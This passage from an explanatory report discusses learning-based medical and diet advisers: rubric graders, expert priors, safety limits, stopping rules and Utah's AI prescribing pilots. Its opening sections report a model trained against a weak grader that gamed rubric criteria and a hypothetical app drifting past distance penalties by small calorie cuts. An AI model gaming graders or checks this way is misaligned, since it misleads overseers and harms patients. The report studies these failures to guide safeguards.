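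At regular intervals during training, the researchers identified the criteria for which the model had just started to earn credit and calculated what share of that credit, by rubric weight, all three panel members rejected. With the weak grader, the share rose from 39% to 65%. With the stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

The researchers also tested the models on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The model trained with the weak grader improved from 0.21 to 0.29, then lost a quarter of that gain as training continued. The other model reached about 0.32 and stayed there.

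Many of the grading errors involved criteria with several parts. For example, a grader might give full credit for asking about pregnancy when the criterion also requires asking about eating disorders. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a related fault, in which graders give high scores to answers that lack the required information or action. On medical tasks, combining explicit checks for that content with rubrics that adapt during training gave better results than fixed rubrics.

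A better grader doesn't help if the rubric leaves out something important. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare the original model with the one trained using the stronger grader. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't. The table shows the panel's average ratings without the rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7.

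| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% penalized errors or unwanted content. The trained model's answers were nearly three times as long and contained more false claims. The imbalance is a plausible cause, but the researchers didn't test this by training another model on rubrics with more penalties.

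This study is only indirect evidence about gaming criteria written by experts, because an AI wrote the rubrics used in training. The researchers also tested the same models with HealthBench's physician-written rubrics and found that the conflict was weaker. In 33% of the conversations where the panel had a clear preference both with and without the rubric, it preferred the trained model when it used the rubric and the original model when it didn't. The figure for the AI-written rubrics was 70%. The physicians' rubrics also gave penalties more weight (22.5%) than the AI-written ones did. The panel could miss the same problems as the graders, although its members agreed with medical experts about as well as experts agree with each other.

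Physicians' rubrics can miss medical errors even when no model has trained on them. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) inserted single medical errors into AI answers and scored both versions. Clinicians reviewed a sample, and in 80% of their reviews they judged that the error could change a diagnosis or treatment. But the score most often stayed the same. On HealthBench, the original answer won only 60% of comparisons, counting ties as half, when chance would give 50%.

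Wrong doses were among the hardest errors to catch, because a physician can't list every wrong number in advance. A rubric that rewards a chatbot for recommending supervision might not penalize it for writing 80 kcal instead of 800. In one test, checking claims against search results caught most of the errors the rubrics had missed, but it also flagged claims in 55% of the unaltered answers.

### When experts were wrong about peanuts

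Expert beliefs are sometimes wrong. British guidelines in 1998 and American ones in 2000 told families to keep peanuts and other allergenic foods away from infants at high risk of allergy. *Randomized Trial of Peanut Consumption in Infants at Risk for Peanut Allergy* (Du Toit, Roberts and colleagues, 2015) reports that studies failed to show a benefit from avoidance and that experts withdrew the advice in 2008, though *Recent Advances in Management of Pediatric Food Allergy* gives the date as 2009. Experts still did not know whether eating peanuts early would prevent the allergy.

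Du Toit and colleagues had noticed that peanut allergy was ten times as common among Jewish children in Britain as among Israeli children of similar ancestry, who usually started eating peanut snacks at about seven months. In the LEAP trial (Learning Early About Peanut Allergy), they randomly assigned 640 infants aged 4 to 10 months with severe eczema, egg allergy or both to either eat peanut regularly or avoid it until age five. The combined figures below come from *Consensus communication on early peanut introduction and the prevention of peanut allergy*.

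| Skin test for peanut at the start | Allergic at five after avoiding peanut | Allergic at five after eating peanut |
|---|---|---|
| No reaction (530 infants) | 13.7% | 1.9% |
| Mild reaction (98 infants) | 35.3% | 10.6% |
| Both groups | 17.2% | 3.2% |

Eating peanut prevented about four in five allergies, or one for every seven infants who ate it. The researchers used no placebo, but they tested nearly all the children for allergy by feeding them peanut under supervision. The protection persisted after a year without peanut, according to *Early introduction of foods to prevent food allergy*. In *Арахис и яйцо в первый год жизни* (2026), Хусаинов reports that food allergy at age six was 31% less common in Melbourne after doctors began recommending peanut and egg in the first year. That study compared two generations of children, so other changes may have contributed.

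Parents' early reports wouldn't have corrected the experts' mistaken advice to avoid peanut. A baby who never eats peanut can't react to eating it, so avoidance seems to work from the first day. In a randomized trial, seven of the 319 infants assigned to eat peanut reacted at their first supervised feeding. An app that learned from early reactions would therefore have recommended avoidance, as the old guidelines did. It took the trial's five-year follow-up to show the benefit of eating peanut.

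Doctors were wrong to assume that suppressing extra heartbeats would save lives, and the Melbourne diet trial contradicted the belief that slow weight loss lasts longer. Experts can also learn from the same incomplete feedback as an app, since a doctor hears most from patients who come back. In that case, adding the experts' opinion to the app's reports counts some of the same evidence twice.

### A rule for weighing experts against reports

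The strength of a prior should depend on the evidence behind it, however many experts endorse it. The advice to avoid peanuts deserved little strength, because studies had failed to support it. Developers should also discount new reports for harms that haven't happened yet and for harmed users who don't respond. For rare harms, a reasonable approximation is:

*effective records = reports × share of harms that have already happened × reporting rate of harmed users relative to others*

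*weight on the experts = strength of the prior ÷ (strength of the prior + effective records)*

The table gives the prior the same weight as data from 50 users. The gallstone rows use the Swedish diet study, in which 11 of 48 hospital cases occurred in the first three months. The reporting rates are invented, except the rate for people who die, which is zero because they can't report.

| New evidence | Effective records | Weight on the experts |
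|---|---|---|
| 200 reports about an early side effect, everyone equally likely to report | 200 | 20% |
| 200 reports about gallstones at three months, everyone equally likely to report | 46 | 52% |
| The same, but harmed users a tenth as likely to report | 5 | 92% |
| 200 reports about sudden death | 0 | 100% |
| A trial that follows all 300 people on a diet until the harm would have appeared | 300 | 14% |

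The experts' view should therefore count for more when harms are late or silent, and for less when a good controlled trial has measured them. It should also usually count for more when harms are rare. Ruling out a 2% risk takes about 150 complete records without a harm, and a 0.2% risk takes about 1,500. Experts who can draw on large trials or national registers may have that many records long before the app does.

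The weights can differ by outcome. An app could rely mainly on experts to judge which plans are dangerous and mainly on users to choose among the rest.

### Disagreement, untested groups and personal goals

Experts often disagree. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analyzed 29,511 cases in which at least two physicians had judged whether an AI answer met a criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Differences between strict and lenient physicians explained little of the variation in grades. The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when the conversation lacked context or used ambiguous wording as when nothing was uncertain. Genuine medical uncertainty made no detectable difference. Asking the user for missing details might therefore settle some disagreements, though missing context and ambiguity explained only about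 3% of the variation.

Averaging experts' estimates when they still disagree can hide a serious warning. Suppose half the experts think a diet harms 0.2% of users and half think it harms 4%. The average is 2.1%, which neither group believes. The system could instead keep both estimates and give each a 50% chance of being right. If harmed users are a tenth as likely as other users to report, 200 reports without a harm would lower the 4% estimate's chance of being right to 31%. That is high enough that a cautious developer would still plan for the higher risk.

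Experts' estimates for groups that trials leave out are partly guesses, so they should count for less. LEAP excluded 76 infants who reacted strongly to the skin test, so its results don't show whether early peanut would be safe for them. The results also don't seem to extend to mothers' diets. *High maternal egg-peanut intake not associated with reduced infant allergy* (Li, 2026) describes a randomized trial in which eating a lot of egg and peanut during pregnancy and breastfeeding didn't reduce those allergies in high-risk infants at age one.

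But a weak prior doesn't make the app's reports more reliable. If 2% of users have an eating disorder, about four of every 200 reports will come from them, or fewer if they are less likely to respond. Without good trials or good reports, the developers have a reason to send these users to a clinician.

Experts know more than most patients about how likely a harm is, but patients can judge how much a benefit matters to them. If the stricter Swedish diet caused both the extra 3 kg of weight loss and the 1-in-92 risk of hospital care for gallstones, then on these two outcomes alone it is worth the risk to someone who considers needing that care less than 92 times as bad as missing out on the extra weight loss. Someone who needs to lose weight before an operation might accept that risk, while someone who wants to look slimmer at a wedding might not.

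A rubric that penalizes every strict diet would lead to the same answer for both people. A system could instead rely on experts to assess the risks and ask patients how much they value the benefits. It would still need to check whether illness is shaping the patient's goal, as when someone with an eating disorder wants to lose more weight.

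## How can safety limits be built into advice that learns from results?

Developers can use an estimate of how often each plan harms people as a penalty or as a constraint. A penalty lowers a plan's score, but a high enough success rate can make up for it, whereas a constraint rules out any plan whose estimated rate of harm is above a set limit, regardless of its success rate.

### Penalties and constraints

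Suppose the app in the two-plan example now has the rate at which each plan seriously harms users. It subtracts ten times that rate from the plan's success rate at eight weeks.

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Penalty (10 × harm rate) | 10 × 0.002 = 0.02 | 10 × 0.02 = 0.20 |
| Score | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Allowed under a limit of 0.5% serious harm? | Yes | No |

B still has the higher score, but the limit excludes it. The two rules are:

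*constraint: maximize success rate, subject to harm rate ≤ 0.005*

*penalty: maximize success rate − λ × harm rate*

Here λ is the number of successes that one serious harm cancels out. As before, plan A scores higher than plan B once λ is above about 11, so a correctly set penalty leads to the same choice as the constraint.

The correct value of λ depends on which plans are available, though. If someone adds a plan C with 90% success and 2% harm, λ has to be above about 27.8 to keep the app from recommending C. With λ set to 12, the app would recommend it, while the 0.5% limit would exclude it without any adjustment. Excluding C could be a mistake, since it has 500 more successes per 1,000 users than A and 18 more serious harms. But with the limit, somebody has to decide to make that exception, whereas the penalty allows it automatically when the success rate is high enough.

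A doctor or regulator can say what rate of serious harm is unacceptable, and an outsider can check whether a plan exceeds it. Choosing λ is harder because it means deciding how many successful diets are worth one hospital stay, and engineers may treat it as one more technical setting to adjust.

A constraint does not penalize harm below the limit. A plan with 41% success and 0.49% harm would rank above plan A, although it would add about three serious harms per 1,000 users for ten more successes. Developers can avoid this by applying the limit first, then ranking the remaining plans with a penalty for harm.

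Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, argues that rules excluding patients from a treatment should not be enforced only through large penalties, because a program that maximizes its score may still choose the treatment if the reward outweighs the penalty. The paper is a narrative review and supports this argument with reasoning rather than an experiment. Zhao also warns that a limit on average harm may be too weak when a rare violation is severe. For example, if average harm across all users were limited to 0.5%, the app could still give plan B to one user in six, as long as everyone else got A. Applying the limit to each plan separately would prevent this.

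### A veto during training

In *Doctor-R1*, Lai, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried a stronger penalty. They trained a small language model to question simulated patients and reach a diagnosis. After each turn, another language model scored the answer from −5 to 5 on eight qualities, including safety, reasoning, medical accuracy and empathy. The reward for the turn was normally a weighted average of these scores, scaled to between −1 and 1. But a negative safety score set the reward to −1, and a negative score for reasoning or accuracy set it to −0.75, however good the rest of the answer was.

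The veto is there because a dangerous answer can still get a high average score. Without the veto, an answer with the worst possible safety score and top marks for everything else would earn 0.68 under the researchers' weights.

In tests, 0.8% of the model's answers were unsafe, compared with 1.8% for a version trained without the veto. The rate was also 1.8% for a version trained without turn-by-turn rewards, so including safety in the average seems not to have helped by itself. But the evidence is thin. If each of the 500 test cases produced one answer, the veto reduced unsafe answers from nine to four, which could easily be chance. The researchers also used their own AI evaluator to judge which answers were unsafe.

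Despite its name, the veto is still a penalty. The model learns to maximize its total reward over a conversation, so an unsafe answer could still increase that total if it raised later rewards enough to outweigh the penalty. The veto also works only during training, so it can't stop an unsafe answer from reaching a patient. Lai and colleagues compare it to *shielding*, in which a separate layer of software blocks unsafe actions. In a diet app, a shield could be a simple program that checks each finished plan and withholds it if the daily calories are too low.

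### Staying close to a trusted policy

A softer limit lets the system change its advice but penalizes it for moving away from a policy that people already trust, such as ordinary medical practice. The KL penalty used in training language models is one example. In the insulin simulation, Laidlaw and colleagues found that the result depends on how the penalty measures distance from the trusted policy.

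Penalizing unusual doses left patients no healthier than the ordinary treatment policy did. The program could give slightly less insulin each time and incur little penalty, while blood sugar drifted far outside the healthy range. The version that improved patients' health also penalized unusual blood sugar levels. A diet app could make the same mistake by cutting 50 kcal a day from a user's plan every week. Each cut would look normal, but after 20 weeks the user would be eating 1,000 kcal a day less. To detect this, the app would have to compare its users' intake and weight with those of people in ordinary care.

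Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a guarantee. Let *r* be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the trusted policy, and measure gains in standard deviations. Then, if *r* is positive:

*true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × distance)) ÷ r*

The distance is the *chi-squared divergence*, calculated by squaring each situation's new share, dividing by its old share, adding up the results and subtracting 1. Raising the share of users on severe diets from 10% to 20% gives a distance of 0.11, while raising it from 1% to 50% gives about 24. With *r* = 0.5, the proxy has to rise by more than 0.29 standard deviations in the first case, and by more than 4.3 in the second, before the formula guarantees any real improvement.

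This kind of limit works well when the trusted policy is decent and better options are close to it. It also requires a proxy that correlates with better health under that policy, and developers need long-term results for some patients to check this. If early success correlates with worse health from the start, the guarantee doesn't apply.

The same limit blocks improvements that require a big change. In three of the simulations, the researchers also trained a program directly on the true reward, which shows how much improvement was possible. The table gives the share of that improvement that the best version of the penalty achieved.

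| Simulation | What the program controlled | Share of the possible improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Blood sugar | Insulin doses | 86% |
| Traffic | A few self-driving cars among human drivers | 84% |
| Pandemic | Lockdown restrictions | 21% |

Even these figures are optimistic, because they come from the penalty strength that worked best on the true reward, which a real health app couldn't observe.

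If the trusted policy never recommends an option, the distance is infinite for any new policy that does, so the soft limit becomes a ban on that option. An app held close to the American allergy guidelines of 2000 would have kept telling high-risk families to avoid peanuts.

### Limits for a diet adviser

A diet adviser that learns from results could first check each plan against safety limits, then rank only the plans that pass. The numbers in this sketch are illustrative, and clinicians would have to set the real ones.

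| What the app checks | Limit | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Eating disorder, now or in the past | No weight-loss plan | Referral to a clinician |
| Pregnancy | No weight-loss plan | Referral to the person's maternity care |
| Age | No weight-loss plan under 18 | Referral to a doctor who treats children |
| Drugs for diabetes or high blood pressure | No plan until the prescriber has reviewed the doses | Referral to the prescriber |
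| Daily energy | At least 1,200 kcal, unless a clinic confirms that it is supervising a stricter diet | The app withholds the plan |
| Rate of loss | At most 1% of body weight a week, averaged over four weeks | The app adds food and asks about symptoms, then refers the user if the fast loss continues |
| Fainting, palpitations or severe abdominal pain | The diet stops | Urgent medical care |

The energy floor is well above the 800 kcal a day that defines a very-low-energy diet. A floor of 800 would let people follow a diet like the one in the DiRECT diabetes trial without the trial's supervision.

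The limit on the rate of weight loss is a backup for people the other checks miss. The people who died on liquid protein were losing about 2% of their median starting weight a week, twice the limit. The user in the Chinese press account lost 3.1 kg a week, which would be within the limit only for someone who weighed at least 310 kg.

Some users will skip questions. Zhao argues that a system should act differently when it is uncertain, for example by asking for more information, narrowing its options or handing the case to a person. If a user who could be pregnant skips a question about pregnancy, the app could ask again and meanwhile offer only advice that is safe in pregnancy.

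Developers also have to expect that if harsher plans have better early results, the app will usually recommend the harshest one allowed. In the earlier severity example, a limit at *d* = 1 leads the app to the best plan. A limit at 1.5 leads to a plan with a quarter less long-run value, and one at 2.5 leads to a harmful plan. Because the app would put most users at the energy floor, the floor should be a level that clinicians would be happy for them to follow, rather than one just above the point of danger.

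The learning program should have no way to change the limits. Staff shouldn't loosen them because of good success rates either, since they are a poor measure of harm.

### When to stop

Some plans will pass every check and still turn out to be dangerous, so the adviser also needs a *stopping rule* that sets in advance how much harm is enough to suspend a plan. For example, a safety board could review each new plan three times and suspend it if the rate of serious harm reaches 0.5%.

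| Users followed so far | Suspend the plan at | Chance of suspension if the true rate is 0.5% | Chance if the true rate is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4 serious harms | 1.9% | 57% |
| 400 | 6 | 1.6% | 81% |
| 1,000 | 11 | 1.3% | 99% |

Over the three reviews, the rule would have a less than 5% chance of wrongly suspending a plan exactly at the limit. It would probably suspend a plan as harmful as B at one of the first two reviews. The board might prefer to suspend a plan after a single unexplained sudden death.

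These chances are accurate only if the board learns about every serious harm, including harm to people who deleted the app. If only one in ten harmed users reports the harm, a true rate of 2% looks like 0.2%, and the board will almost certainly let the plan continue.

The board's members shouldn't profit from the plan's success. A product manager whose bonus depends on growth, for example, has a reason to wait for another month of data before suspending the plan. Clinical trials often use an independent monitoring board, and the trial of the automated diabetes coach had one review adverse events. The board also needs the power to suspend a plan, or at least to publish its advice if the company refuses to follow it.

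### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah is testing several of these limits on real patients. On October 5, 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI issues first prescriptions for mild to moderate acne. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the AI examines photographs of the patient's face and structured medical information, then chooses from a list of approved treatments. It can't prescribe pills, and it accepts only adults without severe acne. The list is a constraint in the strict sense, because the AI can't prescribe a drug that isn't on it, however high its score.

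Physician review becomes lighter in stages:

| Stage | Patients | Review by physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Approve every prescription before it goes out |
| 2 | About 500 more | Check prescriptions every day after the AI has issued them |
| 3 | Everyone after that | Check a sample every week |

KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that patients have weekly check-ins and that those who aren't improving go to a clinician. The company sends the state monthly reports on patient numbers and outcomes.

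The first stage is good at revealing the AI's obvious mistakes but not at detecting rare harms. If a treatment seriously harmed 0.5% of patients, there would be a 61% chance of seeing no cases among the first 100. That may be acceptable for fairly low-risk treatments like acne creams, but for severe diets, the same schedule would relax supervision before anyone could know how dangerous they were.

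Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in real cases. This suggests that the AI prescribes as clinicians would, but the agreement rate doesn't measure whether patients' skin improved or how many had side effects.

The physicians overseeing the AI pilot are not fully independent, because the company's chief medical advisor, Zaid Fadul, is one of them. Fadul told KSL that the program might one day accept patients from age 13 if the data are good, and that the company is exploring birth control. Revising limits as evidence accumulates is reasonable, but good results in adults with acne wouldn't show that the AI can safely prescribe birth control, which has different risks.

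Utah had already approved a separate pilot by Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. The pilot covers 192 drugs, and physicians review the first 250 patients' cases in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) shows how an app can check what patients tell it. Under the pilot's terms, patients prove their identity and photograph the label or pill bottle. The AI matches the names, then looks for a more recent prescription in a national database. If it finds a different dose, a physician takes over. The AI also asks about side effects, other medicines and recent changes in health.

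Either the state's AI office or Doctronic can end the pilot at any time and for any reason. This lets the office act quickly, but it isn't a stopping rule because it doesn't set in advance how much harm would end the pilot. Doctronic must report complaints and any harm from a renewal "of which Participant becomes aware". This requirement can miss harm, because a patient who has a bad reaction and goes to a hospital may never tell the company.

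Doctors and state officials have disagreed about whether these safeguards are enough. In an April letter to the AI office, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) strongly recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that it looked forward to involving the board more in vetting and overseeing pilots. Members of the board then took part in developing the acne pilot.

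Press accounts of the acne pilot don't mention the AI learning from patients' results, so the pilot is an example of limits on what an AI can prescribe rather than on what it can learn. If Nolla later trained the AI on the weekly check-ins, the approved list would still restrict its choices, but the AI could come to favor whichever listed treatment gave the best early results.

### What safety limits cost

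A calorie floor with no exceptions would withhold some of the most effective diets. It would have ruled out DiRECT's diet, which put many people's diabetes into remission, and TEMPO's severe diet, which led to much more weight loss than the moderate one. The exception for supervised diets avoids much of this problem, provided that the app has a clinic confirm the supervision rather than just asking users to tick a box. People who live far from a clinic or can't afford one would still miss out on these diets.

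Users can also give false answers. Doctronic can check a prescription against a label and a database, but no label shows that someone has an eating disorder. If 200 of an app's 10,000 users have an eating disorder and half of them say so, the app refers 100 and misses 100. If its questions also wrongly flag 5% of the other users, it turns away another 490 people who could have used a plan safely. Stricter questions would catch more people with eating disorders but also turn away more people without them. The energy floor and the limit on the rate of weight loss protect users who didn't answer truthfully, though users can report a false weight too.

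People who are refused a diet by the app may choose a more harmful one elsewhere. Suppose a severe diet would harm 2% of them if they followed it through the app, a moderate diet would harm 0.2%, and a crash diet from social media would harm 4%. Refusing the severe diet reduces total harm only if fewer than about 47% of these users turn to the crash diet and the rest accept the moderate one. The app can make the crash diet a less likely choice by explaining the refusal and offering an alternative, such as a moderate plan or an appointment. To find out whether this works, the developers would have to follow the people they turned away, who no longer appear in the app's results.

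The hardest problem is that a limit on harm requires an estimate of harm. The 0.5% limit excludes plan B only if someone knows that B seriously harms 2% of its users, and the eight-week answers don't show this. If developers treat missing data as zero harm, B falls within the limit. Laidlaw and colleagues similarly object that constraints in general replace the problem of designing a good reward with the problem of specifying good limits.

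Most of the diet adviser's limits avoid this by using things the app can ask about or measure, such as age, calories and rate of weight loss. But those are proxies too. A diet could provide 1,300 kcal a day, cause only slow weight loss and still contain far too little protein.

Developers could treat every new plan as over the safety limit until evidence shows otherwise. To rule out a 0.5% rate of serious harm with 95% confidence, they would need to follow about 600 people for long enough that the harm would have appeared, and find no cases. The app can't collect this evidence without giving people plans that are still treated as unsafe, so the evidence would have to come from supervised trials.
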